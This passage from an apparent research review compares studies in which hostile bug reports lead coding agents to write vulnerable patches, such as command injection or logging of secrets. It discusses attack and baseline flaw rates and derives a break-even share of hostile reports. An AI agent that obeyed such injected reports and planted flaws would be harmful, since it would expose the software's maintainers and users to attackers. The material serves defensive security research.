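But the missing revisions can't explain the whole drop. In Chen and colleagues' tests of mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 53% of patches contained the flaw without any revision, about twice the highest rate in the rerun.

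The models also differed, which is another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues found that reports prepared for one model often worked about as well on others, which counts against this explanation. But they tested only Claude and Gemini models, and the rerun used neither.

The rerun also used a stricter check for flaws. A patch could easily meet the Bandit and calling conditions and still fail Trad and colleagues' check for the specific intended flaw.

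Trad and colleagues' own reports did far better on the strict check, with the flaw in 75% to 82% of patches, but the team had selected reports that had worked on another model. The gap between the two attacks therefore overstates how much stronger the newer one is. Unfamiliarity with the older attack probably doesn't explain the gap, since two of SWExploit's four researchers, Simin Chen and Baishakhi Ray, also worked on the rerun.

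Chen and colleagues had earlier adapted the attack by Peng and colleagues and found even lower rates. The adapted version left a reachable flaw in 0% to 5% of correct patches from Claude models and 11% to 20% of those from Gemini models. The difference from the original study was largest for Claude Sonnet 4 in mini-SWE-agent. The rate was 0%, whereas Peng and colleagues found a flaw in 67.6% of correct patches from the same model and scaffold.

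The difference in the type of flaw explains most of that contradiction. The 67.6% is for the suggestion to log sensitive information, which Chen and colleagues did not test; they tried to introduce command injection. The closest flaw in the original study is code injection, and Claude Sonnet 4 in mini-SWE-agent never added that either. In both studies, then, the model resisted requests to run outside text.

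The rates probably also fell because the later test counted a flawed function only if other code called it. According to Chen and colleagues, the older attacks often led the agent to write a dangerous function that nothing else in the program used, and Peng and colleagues' judge could still count such a function. The later test also changed the flaw itself, so it is unknown how much each change contributed.

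The attack by Przymus and colleagues lost most of its effect in the same way. Against SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, 10 of their 14 reports meant to insert a flaw had succeeded. When Chen and colleagues adapted the attack, the same agent and model left a reachable flaw in only 5% of correct patches. Success was also harder in the adapted version, because the attack started from genuine bug reports and Chen and colleagues counted only patches that fixed the bug.

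In all three cases, researchers reran an older attack to compare it with a new one, so they had little incentive to get the best results from it, unlike the researchers who introduced it. A rate from the original paper is probably close to what an attacker can achieve under favourable conditions, while a rate from a rerun is closer to what happens when someone reuses an attack in a setting it wasn't designed for.

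### Why clean rates range from under 1% to about 75%

Rates of insecure code vary even more without an attacker than with one. Sajadi and colleagues confirmed a new flaw on fewer than 1% of issues for every tool they tested, although they cite earlier studies in which 30% to 50% of the code from AI assistants was vulnerable. For most agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, about three-quarters of the working solutions were vulnerable.

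The choice of tasks explains most of this, since every benchmark task offers an opening for a serious mistake and most ordinary bug fixes do not. The counting method also matters a lot. Sajadi and colleagues ran three scanners on SWE-agent's patches for 2,294 issues and got 1,057 new warnings, or about 46 for every 100 issues. Only 54 warnings remained when they required two scanners to flag the same file, and a manual review confirmed four flaws. Counting every warning as a flaw would have given a total more than 250 times as high.

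This probably explains much of the gap between Sajadi and colleagues' results and the higher rates that Peng and colleagues reported without an attacker. Both studies took their bugs from SWE-bench, and Peng and colleagues drew theirs from a subset of the same 2,294 issues. Peng and colleagues' judge found one of the four flaws in up to 6.0% of correct patches, while the highest rate in Sajadi and colleagues' study was 0.48% of issues, for the agent OpenHands. Dividing by correct patches instead of all issues would raise the OpenHands figure to at most 1.6%. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the agents, or from a model judge that flagged patches a human reviewer would have cleared.

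The rate of insecure code without an attacker also depends on the surrounding code, as experiments by Sun and colleagues showed. They also cite research in which a tool's suggested edits repeated insecure patterns from the programmer's recent edits. A project with a poor security record is therefore likely to have a higher rate without an attacker than a published average.

### How many hostile reports would equal ordinary error

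Even accurate rates would not show whether attackers or ordinary mistakes cause more flaws in a particular project. That also depends on how many of its bug reports are hostile. Let a be the attacked rate, b the clean rate and q the hostile share of reports. Out of N reports, the hostile ones lead to aqN flawed patches and the honest ones to b(1 − q)N. These numbers are equal when

aq = b(1 − q), or q = b / (a + b).

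If a is 50% and b is 5%, the break-even share is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. In 1,000 reports, 91 hostile ones would lead to about 45 flawed patches, and so would the 909 honest ones. If an agent makes fewer ordinary mistakes and a stays the same, fewer attacks are needed to produce as many flawed patches as the honest reports do. With b at 0.5%, the share falls to about 1%, and ten hostile reports would lead to five flawed patches, about as many as the 990 honest ones.

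With the rates from Peng and colleagues' smaller run, the break-even share of hostile reports is 1.5% for Kimi K2 and 33% for Qwen3-Coder. The formula attributes every flaw in a hostile report's patch to the attack, which overstates the attack's effect when the clean rate is high. Qwen3-Coder would have written about half of those flaws anyway. If we count only the extra flaws, every report would have to be hostile for the attack to cause as many flaws as ordinary error does with this model.

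Both rates have to be counted the same way. For SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, Peng and colleagues found a rate of 56.3% with an attacker and 1.4% without one, which gives a break-even share of 2.4%. Sajadi and colleagues found a rate of 0.17% without an attacker for SWE-agent with an older Claude model, and using that in place of the 1.4% lowers the break-even share to 0.3%. Much of that eightfold difference could come from the stricter review.

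If a defensive filter stopped half of the hostile reports and no honest ones, the effective rate under attack would fall from 50% to 25%, and the break-even share would roughly double.

Nobody has measured q. It probably varies widely, because Przymus and colleagues expect attackers to concentrate on valuable projects and widely used libraries. Requiring people to register wouldn't keep q low, since attackers can buy fake accounts. In the example with a clean rate of 0.5%, ten malicious reports from one person could cause as many errors as almost a thousand honest reports. Przymus and colleagues recommend that projects log signs of misuse, such as repeated repair requests from unknown users. Projects could use those logs to make a first rough estimate of q, although a careful attacker would try not to stand out.

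A flaw planted by an attacker is worse than an accidental one of the same type. The attacker knows what to look for and can find it by reading the merged patch, whereas an accidental flaw may go unnoticed for years. If a planted flaw does w times as much harm as an accidental one, the break-even share becomes b / (wa + b). With w at 10, it falls from 9% to 1% in the first example and from 1% to 0.1% in the second.

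The value of w is as uncertain as that of q and depends on which flaws the attacker can get an agent to write. For example, a planted log message may do less harm than an accidental command injection.
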